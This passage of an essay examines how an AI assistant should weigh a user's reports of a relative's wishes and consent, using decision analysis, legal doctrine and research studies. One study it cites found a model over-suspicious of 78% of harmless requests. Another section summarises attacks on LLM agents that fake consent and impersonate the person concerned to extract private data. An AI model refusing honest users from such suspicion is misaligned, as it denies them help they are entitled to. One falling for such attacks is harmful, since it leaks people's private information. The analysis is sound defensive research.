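An assistant that believes nearly everything Ana says might set *p* at 0.97, which makes the value of sending the email +2.7. Doubling the weight on Ben's welfare lowers that only to +2.4, because the assistant thinks it is very unlikely to harm him. It would have to weigh his welfare more than ten times as heavily as Ana's before it decided not to send the email. With weights like that, it would also refuse when it had excellent evidence that Ben agreed, because even a 3% chance of being wrong would be too much.

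Giving Ben's interests extra weight can even make things worse for him. Suppose Ana writes that he would be relieved to have a summer without the cottage. He would gain 5 units from that summer if she is right and lose 10 if she is wrong. An assistant that gives her claim a probability of 0.9 expects Ben to gain 3.5 units on average, so doubling his weight makes it more likely to send the email. But if the right probability is 0.5, Ben would lose 2.5 units on average if it did.

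### Rates that nobody has measured

One objection is that the calculation depends on invented numbers, so an assistant that computed a belief to two decimal places would be pretending to know the real ones.

But the assistant can't avoid estimating these rates. If it takes Ana at her word, it assumes she would almost never say this when it was false, and if it ignores her, it assumes she would say it equally often whether or not it was true. Both assumptions are extreme, and a rough range is better. If the probability of a false "yes" is between 0.45 and 0.75, the assistant's belief in the convenient report is between 0.55 and 0.67. Ben is then probably willing, but there is a large chance that he isn't. This estimate is precise enough for the assistant to see that the inconvenient report would be much stronger evidence.

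Models of motives can also help narrow the range. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which a speaker chooses what to say by weighing the listener's benefit against her own, and the listener works backwards from her words, her incentives and how benevolent she seems. In Ana's case, Ben's benefit would have to replace the listener's. In short written scenarios, four large language models without special training in reasoning matched this model closely, with correlations of about 0.79 to 0.91. For real sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2, and a reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised them to 0.31 at most. The language models tested are older ones, but a message from Ana with three paragraphs about her summer is more like the videos than the scenarios.

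A language model may not use even an accurate rate properly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A given likelihood ratio always shifts log-odds by the same amount. The average shift was fairly constant over most starting probabilities, but it was the wrong size. On questions with four choices, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so it should cause no shift. The two models tested on this still moved substantially towards the source's answer, even when the researchers said the source was never right. If larger models share this fault, telling an assistant to "treat the user's claims about others as weak evidence" may not make it discount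 them enough.

### Honest users

Some users will feel insulted if an assistant doesn't believe what they say about their own family. Most are telling the truth as they see it, and discounting their account can sound like an accusation.

The assistant suspects Ana of less than she might fear. When she wants the cottage, the assistant puts a 40% chance on her report being wrong. Half of that comes from ordinary mistakes she would make even with nothing to gain. Her interest in the cottage adds the other 20 percentage points, most of which could be wishful thinking or forgetting rather than lying.

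The objection is more serious when an assistant's suspicion comes from somewhere other than the user. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a language model on invented documents about why people use AI. The copy that had read about mostly exploitative users saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Its judgements of ambiguous requests did not change with whether the user's earlier requests suggested good or bad purposes, though the other models' judgements changed considerably. It also gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, so its suspicion burdened honest users without protecting anyone from dishonest ones. A reasonable discount should start from how often this kind of claim is wrong and shrink when evidence about the particular user supports it.

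### Replacing Ana's knowledge with a stereotype

The less an assistant believes a user, the more it relies on what it already thought. If it has never heard from the person being described, its assumptions about them may be little more than a stereotype. Suppose a woman writes that her 81-year-old mother wants to keep working in the family shop. The assistant may start with a 10% chance that this is true, based on what it has read about people in their eighties. Even if it judges that the daughter would be six times as likely to say this if it were true than if it were false, its belief rises only to 40%. It might then gently suggest that the mother would prefer to rest, even though the daughter has seen her refuse to retire four times.

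This is the most damaging objection, because a calculation that looks careful can overrule the one person who knows. The problem is even worse in models that also estimate the speaker's reliability, since an unexpected report lowers that estimate, and users with unusual relatives would lose credibility by describing them accurately.

If the assistant knows only the mother's age, it knows very little about her, and it should start nearer to even odds rather than treat a generalisation as a fact about her. It should also take into account what the daughter has seen. Four refusals to retire are much more likely if the mother wants to keep working than if she doesn't, so they are evidence of what she wants, provided the daughter is describing them honestly. But neither step fully removes the problem, because the assistant may not notice that its starting odds came from a stereotype.

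Stereotypes about the user can also distort how much an assistant believes a report. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated meaningless statements that came from either a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New-Age wording, the models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible, whereas people in the original study favoured the scientist. When Guan replaced them with equally meaningless statements in physics vocabulary, every model rated the spiritual leader lower than before. The models seem to have judged whether the words suited the speaker. An assistant that did this with families might believe a mother about what a child wants and doubt a father who said the same.

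Developers can check whether the discount depends on who is reporting by changing only the description of that person. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* uses descriptions such as "a Black male professor" and "another participant", and asks the model how reliable each reporter is. A similar test for family reports could keep the message about Ben fixed and vary whether it comes from a sister, a stepbrother or a user writing in a second language. If the discount changes, the developers should have a reason for the change beyond the label.

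### A rule that users can learn

A policy such as "discount every convenient claim by a third" is easy to apply, but users will soon learn it and, as in the cheap-talk model, exaggerate to compensate.

Believing every report that seems to go against the user's interests is no safer. Ana could write, "Ben really wanted August, but he's insisting that I take it." The message concedes that Ben wanted August, but it still ends with her getting the cottage. At first, people might be 15 times as likely to send such a message when it is true as when it is false. If they learn that it works, and send it ten times as often when it is false, the ratio drops to 1.5, the same as for Ana's plain "Ben is willing".

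The assistant should therefore consider what the user would gain from the whole message, not just whether part of it sounds reluctant. Its developers need to keep re-estimating the rates from cases where the truth comes out, since users will adapt. Evidence that is hard to produce unless the claim is true, such as a message from Ben himself, stays more reliable than any particular wording. Users will learn to provide such evidence too, but the easiest way for Ana to get a message from her brother Ben is to ask him.

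## When the user says that someone has agreed

If Ana does ask her brother and he says yes, she can tell the assistant that Ben has agreed to let her have the cottage. This is reported consent, which is more than saying "Ben is happy".

### What consent adds to a wish

Knowing what someone wants helps you treat them well, but their consent changes what you may do. If Ana takes Ben's bicycle when nobody has asked him, she takes it without permission, even if he would gladly have lent it and doesn't mind when he finds out. If he lends it grudgingly, she has permission, even though he would rather keep it at home. An assistant could therefore be 95% sure that Ben wants something and still not have his consent.

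Only Ben can consent, unless he has authorised someone else to consent for him. Other people can estimate his wishes, and the medical studies suggest that a simple statistical rule may do so about as well as his sister. But even a perfect estimate isn't permission, because Ben hasn't agreed to anything.

Consent also covers a particular act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises American law on agents (people who act on someone else's behalf). Under section 8.06, an agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as profiting from the job, if the person they act for consents. The consent must cover a specific act or a specified type of act, and the agent must have asked for it in good faith and disclosed any facts that would reasonably affect the answer. Ana isn't Ben's agent when she asks him for the cottage, but the same conditions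 are a useful test of her report. Her report that Ben agreed means much less if she didn't tell him about the friends she has invited.

Permission usually lasts only until the person who gave it takes it back. If Ben says yes in January but tells Ana in March that he needs the last week, she no longer has his permission. A bargain is harder to undo. If Ben gave up August in exchange for Easter and has already had Easter, he can't fairly just change his mind.

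Ana may not need Ben's consent for everything she has in mind. *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a police search, quotes a property treatise's rule that each co-owner may use the whole property as if they were its only owner, limited only by the others' equal right. Under that rule, Ana can stay at the cottage all August without asking anyone. She does need Ben's consent to keep him out, which a confirmed booking would do because the caretaker would then turn him away.

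### Three sentences about August

If Ana says "Ben wouldn't mind," she hasn't said that he agreed. The assistant can still put the dates in her own calendar, look up trains, and draft a text asking Ben whether she can have the month, but it shouldn't tell the caretaker that anything is settled.

If the user says "Ben said it was fine," the assistant doesn't know what Ben was asked. He may have agreed to all of August or only to a long weekend. The assistant could reasonably ask the caretaker whether August is free and mention that Ben still has to confirm.

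When Ana says "Ben agreed that I can have it from the 1st to the 31st", she is reporting an agreement with specific limits. If this is true, she can have the place to herself on those dates. She can't stay into September or rent the place to strangers, because Ben hasn't agreed to either.

The third sentence permits the most if it is true, but it isn't necessarily much better evidence. Ana can type two dates as easily as "fine". Some people who would exaggerate a brother's good mood would hesitate to invent a conversation, especially one he could deny. A precise claim is therefore probably a little more credible, at least until users learn that naming dates gets the email sent.

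### Signs that come from Ben

Agency law has a long-standing rule on when an outsider may rely on someone who claims to speak for another person. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a person has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that person is authorised and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The principal is the person whose legal position is at stake, and a manifestation is anything he says or does that conveys assent.

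Suppose Ben told the caretaker last year, "Ana handles the bookings for both of us", and privately told Ana never to book August without asking him. If Ana books August anyway, the caretaker can hold Ben to it, because he led her to believe Ana could book for him and she couldn't have known about the private instruction. She can't hold him to it if she heard about the arrangement only from Ana. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts, states that this kind of authority can never arise solely from the supposed agent's own acts. New York courts apply the same rule, and in New York Courts' *1230 Park Assoc., LLC v Northern Source, LLC*, the judges added that it holds especially where the outsider made no reasonable inquiry. A recent decision summarised by the New York Appellate Digest (2026) repeats the old warning that people who deal with an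 agent do so at their peril and must find out what the agent is actually allowed to do.

Some of the disputes involve relatives. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Carlson v. Taylor* (1969), Frank Taylor had apparently done the early negotiating over a farm with one set of buyers, but when it was time to close, his sister Mary came to bargain for her own price. The court did not find "the slightest evidence" that she had given him actual authority to sell without her approval. In New Jersey, a buyer who had dealt with an owner's daughter could not rely on apparent authority. Riker Danzig's *NJ Appellate Division Contrasts Apparent Versus Actual Authority* (2025) explains that he didn't know the owner existed until after he had signed the contract, so he can't have relied on anything the owner had said or done.

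For an assistant, the most useful part of this doctrine is the question of where a belief comes from. An email from Ben, a shared calendar in which he has marked August as Ana's, or his instruction to the caretaker would all be evidence from Ben himself. Ana's message wouldn't be, however many times she sends it, and neither would the assistant's email to the caretaker. If the assistant writes "Ben has agreed" because Ana said so, the caretaker may think she has heard it from two sources when she has only Ana's word.

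The doctrine of apparent authority is a poor guide to how much the assistant should believe. It decides who bears the loss after a deal has gone wrong, and for that purpose an agent's word alone isn't enough to establish authority. Ana's word, like other hearsay, is still some evidence that Ben agreed. If he really did agree, the law doesn't require apparent authority either, because actual authority is enough.

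A sign from Ben can also be too weak for the assistant's purposes. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority exists. The caretaker might therefore be entitled to rely on Ben's remark from last year even if he has since changed his mind. This protects her, and Ben could have prevented the problem by telling her. But if an assistant wants to know whether Ben agrees to give up this August, the fact that he once let Ana handle the bookings is weak evidence.

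The rule works in commerce because it places the loss on someone who could have avoided it. A lender who doesn't check loses his money, and a principal who gives misleading signs has to honour the deal. If the assistant doesn't check, Ben loses his holiday or the caretaker loses a month's bookings. The assistant loses nothing, so its developers have to build in the caution a lender would learn from experience.

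### A mistaken belief and a refusal at the door

American search law is more forgiving of mistakes about consent. *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) began when Gail Fischer told Chicago police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her and was asleep in "our" apartment. She let them in with her key, and they found cocaine. She had moved out almost a month earlier and had no authority to admit them. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the entry was still lawful if the facts available at the time would have led a reasonable person to believe she had that authority. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether they would have.

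The majority reasoned that police constantly have to judge facts, and that the Constitution requires them to be reasonable but not always right. It compared Rodriguez to a householder whose home the police search under a warrant based on reliable-looking but false information. In the majority's view, the search inconveniences the householder but doesn't violate his rights. But under the ruling, even if someone says outright that she lives in a place, the circumstances may be suspicious enough that officers have to inquire further. Ana's earlier message that Ben "will be annoyed" would be such a circumstance.

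Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed about who should bear the risk of error. The police could have applied for a warrant, nobody was about to flee or destroy evidence, and a warrant would have meant only some delay and paperwork. He argued that if the police preferred to rely on Fischer's word, they should accept the consequences when it turned out to be wrong. His argument is the stronger one for Ana's case, because Ben has a phone and contacting him is an easy alternative to guessing.

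Fischer's claim also differed from Ana's claim that Ben has agreed to stay away. Fischer said the apartment was partly hers, so she could admit people in her own right. She didn't say Rodriguez had agreed. Ana makes Fischer's kind of claim when she writes, "It's my cottage too, and I'd like to stay there in August." But when she writes that Ben has agreed, she is reporting a decision that only he could make. The closer precedent is *Stoner v. California*, a 1964 case in which a hotel clerk let the police into a guest's room. The court ruled the search unlawful because the right belonged to the guest, and only he or someone acting for him could waive it. The justices in *Rodriguez* disagreed over what *Stoner* meant, but both sides accepted that a clerk's permission wasn't enough.

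*Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the case about co-owners' rights, also limits *Rodriguez*. Janet Randolph invited police to search the family home for drugs, but her estranged husband Scott was there and refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his refusal made the search unreasonable with respect to him. It noted that no sensible visitor would walk in on one occupant's invitation while another was saying "stay out". When people who share a home disagree about its use, neither has authority over the other, so they have to work it out between themselves, much like a brother and sister who share a cottage.

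Scott's refusal counted because he was there to give it. The court did not require police to look for absent occupants who might object, and it admitted that the distinction was a fine one. Rodriguez, for example, had been asleep in the next room, where a knock would have woken him. The majority thought that seeking out possible objectors would take too much time, lead to repeated disputes over whether the police had tried hard enough, and often change nothing, because many suspects agree to searches when asked. It made an exception for cases in which the police remove someone to avoid hearing him object.

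An assistant should adopt only part of this approach. If Ben has written "please don't book August until we've talked", his objection should prevail over Ana's claim that he is fine with it, unless she can show that he has since changed his mind. But the assistant shouldn't adopt the rule that absent people lose, because Ben is absent from nearly every conversation Ana has with it and so would nearly always lose. The exception is worth keeping, because if Ana asks the assistant to take Ben off the email thread before it writes to the caretaker, his silence afterwards doesn't show whether he agrees.

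An objection isn't always decisive, either. The court stressed that police may enter despite an occupant's objection in order to protect someone from violence, for example while she collects her belongings and leaves. Likewise, an assistant helping a frightened user move out doesn't need her partner's permission.

### Being able to show consent

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, an organisation that uses someone's personal data on the basis of their consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

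A record made by the party that benefits isn't enough to show that someone agreed. The telecoms company Orange România had contracts stating that customers agreed to its keeping copies of their identity documents. In *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a clause can't demonstrate consent if the company ticked the box itself before the customer signed. An assistant could easily do the same thing if the caretaker's booking form has a field for "other owner has agreed" and the assistant fills in "yes" because Ana told it to. The form would then record Ben's consent even though Ben had no part in it.

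This rule suits cases where the person affected may never learn what happened and could hardly prove that he didn't agree, while the organisation can easily keep a record. It makes some real consent unusable because nobody wrote it down. A company can accept that, but a family would find it absurd if Ana had to produce documents before her assistant would help her borrow a ladder. An assistant that demanded proof for everything would also have to read a lot of Ben's messages, which he may mind more than losing the ladder.

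The part about withdrawal is easier to apply. When the assistant writes to the caretaker, it can ask her to accept a change from Ben as readily as she accepts Ana's booking.

### Faked consent between software agents

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) tested what happens when the party claiming consent is hostile. In each simulation, one software agent held private information about a person, and another tried to get it through email or other messages. A language model read the transcripts and rewrote the attacker's instructions to make them more effective, did the same for the defender, then repeated both steps. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025.

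The leakage score in the table depends on how much information leaked and how soon. It is zero if nothing leaked and 100% if the defender revealed everything in its first action.

| Attack and defence | Five scenarios used in the search | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, basic instructions | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Improved attack, basic instructions | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Improved attack, defender requires consent from the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
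| Second improved attack, same defence | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Second improved attack, defender also verifies who is writing | 7.1% | 2.9% |

In the improved attack, the attacker falsely claimed that the person had consented and that the request was urgent. Requiring that person's own confirmation stopped most of the leakage. In the second round, the attacker impersonated the person and supplied the confirmation itself. The jump in leakage from 3.4% to 76.0% looks especially large because the researchers had picked five scenarios with very little leakage at the start. The rise in the other 100 was smaller.

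A rule that Ben must confirm therefore works only as well as the assistant can recognise Ben. The impersonation in these tests was crude. The message came from the attacker's own account, and Zhang and Yang note that this would never work on a human. The full-sized GPT-4.1 resisted it much better, with a score of 6.8%. But in a small trial with a newer model, GPT-5.1, working in a real email account, the attack succeeded three times out of five.

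These attackers are a poor model of Ana. They were instructed to extract the information, and a search over many simulations selected the ones that did it best. Ana hasn't practised on hundreds of copies of her assistant, and most people who say that a brother has agreed believe it. She will also see Ben at Christmas, when a lie could come out. All the attackers sought information they had no right to, so the leakage scores don't measure how often the same defences would obstruct an honest request. The results are a good reason to be strict with unknown software that asks for Ben's medical records, but they don't show how often users lie.

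*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) also included honest requests. It simulated conversations in which one character asked another for private details, such as a bank account number. In the main condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, played the characters. They always shared with someone who was entitled to the information and needed it, and never shared when the person asking had neither a need for it nor a relevant role. They made mistakes more often when the need was real but the wrong person was asking, as when a fellow student requested the bank details that the billing office required for a refund. Something similar could happen with an ordinary user. The caretaker may really need an answer about August by Friday, which makes Ana's request sound more legitimate, but it doesn't make it more likely that Ben has agreed.

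### Which acts need Ben's own word

In the earlier calculation, confirming August was worth 3 units to Ana and would harm Ben by 10 if he was unwilling, so the email is worth sending only if the chance that he is willing is above 70%. Suppose Ana says instead that Ben has agreed to let her sell his canoe. If the sale is also worth 3 units to her but a mistake would harm him by 100, the assistant would have to be more than 97% sure that he agreed. Starting from even odds, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32. A message from Ben could be that strong, but Ana gains from the sale, so her word is much weaker evidence.

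The assistant should get direct confirmation before it sells or gives away someone else's belongings, spends their money, opens their accounts, signs in their name or passes on their medical details. Such acts wrong a person who hasn't agreed to them, and they are hard to undo. The confirmation should come through something the user doesn't control, such as that person's own email address or their login to a booking system. A screenshot from the user is better than nothing, but the user chose what to include in it.

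Ana's word is enough for things she may do anyway and for small favours that relatives commonly do without asking. *Randolph* supports this. The court let visitors assume that anyone living in a house may invite them in, because a household with a different rule is too unusual for a guest to investigate. An assistant can likewise help Ana borrow the ladder unless something suggests that Ben would object. It can also send Ben an invitation if she says he wants to come, because he can decline it.

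The cottage case falls somewhere in between. If Ana reports definite dates and nothing in her inbox contradicts her, the assistant could write to the caretaker, "Ana says that Ben has agreed to her having the cottage from 1 to 31 August." That is true even if Ben hasn't agreed, whereas the assistant couldn't support the claim "Ben has agreed." The caretaker, who knows them both, can then decide whether to ring Ben.

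A strict rule would be hardest on people who can't easily confirm anything, such as the father who has had trouble speaking since his stroke. His daughter's word should be enough to move a physiotherapy appointment, which she can move back, but not to sell his flat. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, he can sign a document that lets her keep acting for him even if he later loses the capacity to decide for himself. The assistant could then rely on his earlier decision.

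## When to ask, when to check and when to act

Most requests don't require hearing from Ben directly, but the assistant may still want to know more before acting on Ana's account of what he wants. It could ask her a clarifying question, look for evidence elsewhere, or do something it can easily undo. Each takes time and some of Ana's patience, so the assistant has to judge which is worth the trouble.

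### What an answer is worth

Decision analysts use "the value of information" to mean the benefit of learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives one common measure of it, the most that someone should pay to find out. An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. If the assistant would email the caretaker regardless of Ana's reply, asking her first would only cause a delay.

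Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Ben is willing at 0.60, as it did for Ana's plain report when she wants the cottage. This time the stakes are higher. Counting both people's interests, confirming August gains 10 units if Ben is willing and loses 40 if he isn't, and leaving the booking alone gains nothing. If *p* is the chance that he is willing, the expected value of confirming is

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40.

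This is positive only when *p* is above 0.80. At 0.60 it is −10, so the assistant shouldn't confirm.

A reliable answer from Ben would change that. Six times in ten he would say yes, and the assistant would confirm the booking and gain 10. Otherwise he would say no, and the assistant would leave the booking alone and lose nothing. The average gain is 6, so his answer is worth 6 units before subtracting anything lost in getting it.

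The assistant could instead ask Ana what Ben said and when. Suppose she gives a specific answer with probability 0.7 if he is willing and 0.2 if he isn't. Half her answers will then be specific (0.6 × 0.7 plus 0.4 × 0.2). A specific answer raises the assistant's probability that Ben is willing to 0.84 (0.42/0.50), and confirming is then worth 2. A vague answer lowers it to 0.36, and the assistant leaves the booking alone. Asking Ana is therefore worth 1 (0.5 × 2).

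The caretaker might also agree to a provisional hold, pencilling Ana in without turning anyone else away. If Ben is willing, Ana gets her August dates, worth the full 10 units. If he isn't, releasing the dates loses only 5, mostly because her friends have to change their plans. The hold's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4.

The table compares these options in this case and two others. In one, the assistant is already 95% sure that Ben is willing. In the other, Ana only wants to borrow his ladder, which has a value of 2 if he is willing and −1 if he isn't. The values don't account for the trouble of asking.

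| Option | Cottage, belief 0.60 | Cottage, belief 0.95 | Ladder, belief 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | −10 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Ana, then decide | 1 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Ask Ben, then decide | 6 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Provisional hold | 4 | 9.25 | none available |

Suppose that the delay and bother of reaching Ben subtract 1 unit. At a belief of 0.60, asking him is the best choice, with a value of 5 against 4 for the hold. At 0.95, the hold is better, with 9.25 against 8.5 for asking. Ana should just take the ladder, because asking first would reduce her gain from 0.8 to 0.2. In the last two columns, questioning Ana has no value, because the assistant would go ahead even if her reply were vague.

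The same thing happens at 0.60 once the caretaker offers a hold. The hold is better than both confirming and doing nothing whether Ana's answer is specific or vague, so her answer can't change the decision. Ben's answer is then worth only 2 more than the hold.

It is tempting to think that the assistant should ask most when it is least sure. But Ben's answer is worth 5 at a belief of 0.50, 8 at 0.80 and 2 at 0.95. It peaks where the assistant is on the point of changing its mind about what to do, which depends on the stakes. (General rules about what makes information valuable have a poor record. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, notes that many have turned out to have counterexamples.)

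### The same calculation in software

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose several questions and score each one by estimating how much the answer would improve its final choice, then subtracting a fixed penalty. The model asked the highest-scoring question if its score was positive and otherwise acted. On tasks such as guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness and choosing a flight, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

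Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used a similar method in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The researchers also compared answering ambiguous questions with and without a chance for the user to correct a wrong answer. On a small model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for their method but increased it for the others. The caretaker's hold rests on the same reasoning, that the assistant can often act first if a mistake is easy to correct.

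These results don't carry over directly to Ben. The assistant needed to learn what the simulated users themselves meant or liked, which they knew best, and they could see when it got this wrong. Similarly, if the assistant books July by mistake, Ana will notice and tell it. If it is wrong about Ben, she may not know, and if she does, the mistake is in her favour, so she has less reason to correct it. Her "perfect, thanks" is therefore poor evidence that Ben is content, even though it is good evidence that the assistant understood her.

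### Questions that invite more than a yes

Asking Ana "Are you sure Ben's OK with this?" is nearly useless because it only invites her to repeat herself. Suppose she would say yes with probability 0.98 if Ben is willing and 0.95 if he isn't. Her yes would then raise the assistant's belief that he is willing from 0.60 to only 0.61.

A better question asks for something Ana hasn't yet said, and its answer would probably be different if she were wrong. The answer to "What did Ben say?" shows whether he said "take it, I'm in Spain" or "I suppose so", and may reveal that he said nothing and Ana was predicting. "When was that?" matters because a yes from January may be out of date. "Did he mean the whole month?" catches the most common mistake about how much he agreed to, but "Which dates did he mention?" is better because Ana has to supply the dates herself instead of agreeing with the assistant's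 suggestion.

The most useful question is often about the other person's reservations, such as "Was there any part of August he wanted?" The answer can give the assistant a new option. If Ben wanted the last weekend, the assistant can leave it out of the booking, and Ana still gets nearly everything she asked for.

A vague request for information leaves the user to work out what the model needs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models to ask better questions by having them practise on a simulated user. The simulated user answers a specific question such as "Which year?", but responds to a request for "more details" by asking what exactly the model needs. The researchers wrote this behaviour into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real people, though most people will find it familiar.

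The assistant should also avoid revealing which answer it needs. If it writes "I can confirm this if Ben agreed to specific dates", Ana knows what to type to get the confirmation.

### Asking Ben or imagining his view

The assistant could suggest that Ana try to see the situation from Ben's perspective, and most people would expect that to help. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several tests of how well people understand others to 336 people online. About two thirds predicted that people would score higher if they tried to take the other person's perspective.

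The 25 experiments in the paper found no such benefit. In the first 15, participants read strangers' emotions from photographs, picked out fake smiles or tried to detect lies. In most of the next nine, they predicted what a partner or a new acquaintance would think of things like activities, films, jokes and art. Across all 25, participants told to imagine the other person's view were slightly less accurate than the rest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Imagining did make people rely somewhat less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

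The final experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. One group of predictors used any method they liked. A second group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and a third spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

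| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 7.55 |

Asking predictably helped, because those predictors had just heard their partner's views on the statements in the test. Predictors who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that a chat with Ben about the summer may not tell Ana much about August. The confidence ratings also didn't differ reliably between the groups. Ana may therefore sound just as certain if she has guessed as if she has asked, so the assistant has to find out which she did.

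Some earlier research seems more favourable to imagining, but it compared two ways of imagining rather than comparing imagining with asking. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* describes studies in which carers of cancer patients who imagined what the patient was feeling tended to rate the patient's symptoms more accurately than carers who imagined themselves in the patient's place. These studies also measured the carers' accuracy poorly.

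An assistant can still benefit from thinking about Ben's side. Eyal and colleagues point out that doing so may lead people to use knowledge they would otherwise overlook. It might remind the assistant of an email about the roof, but it can't provide new information about what Ben wants.

### Looking for evidence beyond Ana's word

Ana's inbox is usually the easiest place to look, because the assistant already has access to it. A message in which Ben asks about August ferries is good evidence, since he wrote it for his own reasons. Not finding one is weak evidence, because siblings often settle things by phone.

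Even this search intrudes on Ana's and Ben's privacy. Ana gave the assistant access to her email so that it could make bookings, and she may not expect it to check what she says about her family. Ben wrote to his sister and may never have imagined that software would read his messages. The assistant can limit the intrusion by searching for the cottage and the month instead of reading the whole correspondence, and by telling Ana that it is doing so. It also shouldn't pass on more than the task needs. If Ben's message mentions his divorce, the assistant should give the caretaker only the dates. *Discursive constructions of family functions in forensic psychiatry* describes a serious failure to do this in Ontario, where the public decisions of psychiatric review boards contained relatives' own diagnoses, love affairs and money troubles.

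Other people may know something too. Suppose Ana's mother and a cousin can each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. The assistant would need both to confirm, because one would raise its belief from 0.60 to only 0.75, while both would raise it to 0.86. But if both heard it from Ana, asking them adds no evidence and embarrasses her in front of her family. Asking the mother whether Ben minds may also start the quarrel everyone hoped to avoid.

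Ben is the best source, and the least awkward way to reach him is through Ana. The assistant can draft a text for her to send: "Are you still OK with me having the cottage from 1 to 31 August? Two friends would come for the second week. No problem if you need some of it." Ben would then know what he was agreeing to and could easily say no. Asking may cause a day's delay, and some irritation if he has already answered the question. If Ana is planning a surprise for him, asking would ruin it.

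Checking is sometimes dangerous. Suppose a woman writes that her husband is fine with her taking the children to her sister's for the weekend, and asks for help with train tickets. She may be planning to leave him, and a message asking him to confirm could put her at serious risk. Patients and carers interviewed for *Approaches and challenges to assessing risk of violence in first episode psychosis* raised a similar worry about domestic violence, and wanted families to be able to share concerns privately. If a user seems afraid of someone, the assistant shouldn't suggest contacting that person or hold the lack of confirmation against the user.

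An assistant should almost never contact a third party without the user's approval, because it can't see enough of the relationship to know that even a friendly email is harmless. The email would also reveal something the user said in confidence. People who learned that their assistant did this would stop telling it about their families, so it would know even less about people like Ben. Above all, contact is rarely necessary. If the assistant doubts that Ben has agreed, it can protect him by declining to confirm the booking and telling Ana why. Contact is acceptable if Ana has arranged it beforehand, for instance by using a booking system that notifies both owners. A disputed holiday doesn't justify an exception, though immediate danger to someone might.

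### How clinicians use what relatives tell them

Doctors have long checked one person's account against another's. They use the term "collateral information" for what they learn about a patient from records or other people.

Clinicians seek a second account most consistently when the patient may be unable to give a full one. *The role of general practitioners in dementia diagnosis* compared 15 guidelines from around the world, all of which recommend involving a relative or another informant. People with dementia may not notice how much they have declined. *Early Dementia Screening* cites evidence that relatives' assessments of a patient's memory match test scores more closely than the patient's own complaints do. But practice falls short of the guidelines. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* cites a British audit in which only a third of patients classified as having dementia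 had an informant's history on record.

*Measuring and Quantifying Collateral Information in Psychiatry* (Owoyemi, Salcone and colleagues, 2021) reports which sources of information seven clinicians at an American psychiatric hospital consulted for 89 sessions. The clinicians used medical records in 70% of sessions and talked to family or caregivers in 22%. When they used any outside source, they learned something about the patient's current condition 78% of the time. Sessions with more sources also tended to lead to more actions, such as changes of medication. This doesn't show that the extra information improved care, because a difficult case could easily lead clinicians both to consult more sources and to take more actions. The clinicians evidently started with what was already on file, and an assistant could sensibly do the same.

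The comparison with Ana is awkward because the doctor has the patient in the room and asks a relative in order to learn more about him, while Ana is describing Ben in his absence. Relatives do well on memory because they can see failures that the patient can't, but they have no such advantage over Ben when the question is what Ben wants.

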